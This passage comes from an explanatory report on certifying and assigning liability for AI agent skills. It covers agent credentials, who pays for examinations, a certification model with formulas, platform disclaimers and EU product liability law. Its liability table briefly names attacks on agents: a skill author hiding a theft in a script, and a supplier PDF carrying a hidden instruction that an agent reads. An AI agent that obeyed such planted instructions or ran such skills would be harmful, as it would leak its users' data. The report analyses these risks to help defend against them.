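Before two agents work together, one can check who issued the other's credential, whether the credential is recent and names the right agent, and whether the skill's permissions fit within the agent's limits. Those limits can only shrink as authority passes from the developer to the operator to the running agent. If the developer's version of the office agent can't make payments, the bookkeeper's firm can't add that permission by editing a policy.

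A credential would help the accountant's agent confirm that the firm's agent has the invoice skill. It wouldn't show that anyone independent had examined the skill, because the skill's distributor issues the credential. *InterSAGE* is a position paper that leaves detailed proofs and performance tests for later work.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a live check. An issuer signs claims about an agent, and anyone who deals with the agent sends it a fresh challenge to test whether its current context and capabilities match those claims. In tests on an Ethereum test network, delays stayed within seconds and each operation cost less than a dollar. But Xu and colleagues assume that the issuer checks claims correctly, so the system will still deliver a false claim if the issuer is careless.

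### Who would pay for an honest examination?

A firm choosing between two invoice skills on a registry can't easily tell which author tested with bills in euros. The careful author gets no more installs for the extra testing, so some careful authors will stop doing it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem for used cars in 1970. A certificate can help by making quality visible, but somebody has to pay for it.

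If a skill's author pays for certification, an examiner who refuses too many skills loses customers. The certifier would resemble the agencies that rate bonds, which earn most of their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Hood compares providers of trust scores to credit bureaus such as Experian, but credit bureaus sell reports largely to lenders, who lose money when a score is too generous.

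If users pay for certification, each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay first. Suppose a thorough examination of a skill costs 2,000 dollars and would save each of a thousand firms 20 dollars. Together they would save 20,000 dollars, but no single firm would pay for the examination. A trade association could collect a small fee from each firm, or the runtime vendor could cover the cost from subscriptions.

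Whoever pays, the examiner also needs something to lose. Suppose a proper reading costs her 50 dollars of time, one skill in 627 is malicious (the rate in *Do Not Mention This to the User*), and a proper reading would catch it. If c is the cost of reading, p the share of malicious skills and q the chance that a victim traces the harm back to her, signing without reading is unprofitable only if a bad certificate costs her more than

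c / (p × q).

That is about 31,000 dollars if victims trace every case, and about 310,000 if they trace only one in ten. An examiner who disclaims all liability risks only her reputation, which may matter a lot to a well-known auditor but very little to an anonymous website.

### A threshold that earns access

Zhang and Xu model how certification could reward the maker of an agent with guaranteed access to a platform. If the platform where a user has an account can block any agent, the maker fears losing access and invests little. If users can bring any agent, the maker has too little reason to prevent harm to other people. With certification, the platform must admit an agent that meets a published risk limit and may refuse any other.

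The expected harm K falls as the maker invests more (i):

K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i).

Here ρ₀ is the harm with no investment, and ρ₁ measures how well investment reduces it. To get under a limit K̄, the maker has to invest at least

i = (ρ₀ / K̄ − 1) / ρ₁.

Zhang and Xu choose ρ₀ = 0.15 and ρ₁ = 2 as an illustration. The best limit in their simulation is 0.0305, so the maker has to invest 1.96.

| Rule | Maker's investment | Welfare lost compared with the ideal |
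|---|---|---|
| The platform can block any agent | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| Users can bring any agent | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| The platform must admit certified agents | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Certification beats both alternatives for any limit between 0.022 and 0.047, which by the formula corresponds to a required investment of about 2.9 at the strict end and 1.1 at the loose end. A looser limit requires little more than makers would invest anyway, and a stricter one makes qualifying too expensive. The exact figures are weak evidence because the values are assumed rather than estimated, and the paper's results table gives an expected harm of 0.020 at an investment where the formula gives 0.0305.

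Even in this model, meeting the best limit isn't worthwhile for the maker without a subsidy, reduced liability or other extra help. The author of a free skill has less to gain, because his users get the benefit of fewer approval prompts. Registries could reward him at little expense by ranking his skill higher in search results.

A certification standard also has to be easier for honest authors to meet than for malicious ones. Requiring a clean scan doesn't achieve this, because a malicious author can edit a package until it passes. A deposit that is forfeited if the skill proves malicious would cost a malicious author more than an honest one. A declared capability list that the runtime enforces would also hinder malicious authors more, because it could block the theft they planned.

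Zhang and Xu want agents to be certified for specific tasks. Approval to compare products would not extend to paying for them, and the standard would be strictest for irreversible or costly actions. Skills suit this approach well, since each one packages a particular kind of task.

### Who answers for the harm?

Skill platforms rarely say clearly who is responsible when a third party's skill causes harm, and their terms tend to leave the risk with the user. skills.sh's *Terms of use* mention automated security scans but add that the site "cannot guarantee the quality, safety, correctness, or security" of any skill, and that users should review the skill and its source themselves. The registry agentskill.sh rejects liability for any damage from listed skills, and the *Terms of Service* of Agent Skills Finder, a smaller directory, are similar. Even SkillShield's *Terms of Service*, which cover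 a skill scanner, exclude liability for damages from using any skill.

Zhang and Xu propose that responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. Applied to the invoice skill, that principle gives different answers for different failures:

| What went wrong | Best placed to prevent it | Obstacle to compensation |
|---|---|---|
| The author hid a theft in `total.py` | The author | He may be anonymous or abroad |
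| The registry ignored reports about the skill | The registry | Its terms disclaim liability |
| The examiner signed without reading | The examiner | The firm may have no contract with her |
| The runtime never applied the firm's deny rule | The vendor | Its licence may exclude such losses |
| The firm switched to a model nobody had tested | The firm | It bears its own loss |
| A supplier's PDF carried a hidden instruction | The supplier, or whoever hacked it | The firm has to prove who wrote it |

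These failures can combine. An author's theft might succeed only because the examiner didn't read the script and the firm ran it without a sandbox, and a court would then have to divide the blame.

Zhang and Xu's list of liable parties includes the agent's maker, the platform, the account holder and the certifier, but not the author of a skill that the agent loads. They would hold the certifier liable for corrupt or grossly negligent reviews, ignoring known risks and breaking its own procedures. An examiner who followed a published procedure and still missed the theft would apparently not be liable. Insurance could cover that gap, and Zhang and Xu suggest that makers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond.

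### What EU product law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't at fault, and it expressly counts software as a product, including software that users reach over a network. A manufacturer can't escape this liability to an injured person by writing "as is" in a contract. Three limits matter for skills:

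- The directive exempts free and open-source software that somebody develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This probably protects many hobbyists who publish skills, but a company that publishes them to support a paid product may not qualify.
- Information is not a product. `total.py` is software, whereas SKILL.md is prose and resembles a manual. Since the prose also directs a machine, a court could decide either way.
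- Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain losses. These are death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and destroyed or corrupted data not used for work.

If the invoice skill leaked the firm's records, the firm couldn't claim under the directive. A consumer whose passwords a skill had stolen would also struggle, because a privacy violation or a purely financial loss doesn't create liability on its own. A family would have a stronger claim if a defective commercial skill had wiped its photos.

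Endorsing a skill may increase a company's legal risk. A manufacturer can be liable for another company's defective component if it authorised or consented to the component's integration. Merely making the integration technically possible doesn't count as consent. A runtime vendor that approves particular skills may therefore take on more risk than one that lets users install whatever they like. An online marketplace can also become liable if it leads consumers to think it supplies the product itself and then fails to name a responsible business in time. A "verified by us" badge could count against the marketplace. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their claims about skills modest, even when they check the skills carefully.

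### What a certificate would change in law

No court appears to have ruled yet on harm from an agent skill, so the legal effect of a certificate has to be inferred from general rules, which differ between countries.

A voluntary certificate wouldn't exempt a manufacturer from the EU directive, though a court might consider it when deciding whether the skill was defective. The directive lets a court presume a defect if the manufacturer failed to disclose evidence, the product broke mandatory safety requirements, or it obviously malfunctioned. Lacking a voluntary certificate is not one of these grounds. If lawmakers required certification for some skills, not having it could help a victim prove a defect.

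In contract law, a certificate matters most when the firm has paid for it, because the examiner has then made the firm a specific promise. "Stays within declared capabilities" is much easier to enforce than "safe", since a logged connection to an undeclared server would prove it false. A firm that only found the certificate on a registry might have to show that the examiner owed it a duty of care, which is harder.

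A certificate could also help the firm defend itself. If a supplier sued over leaked bank details, the firm could show that it had chosen an examined skill instead of an unknown one. That defence would be weaker if the certificate had expired or named a different model from the one the firm was running. A court could use the certificate's dates, file hashes and tested model to judge whether the firm had relied on it reasonably.
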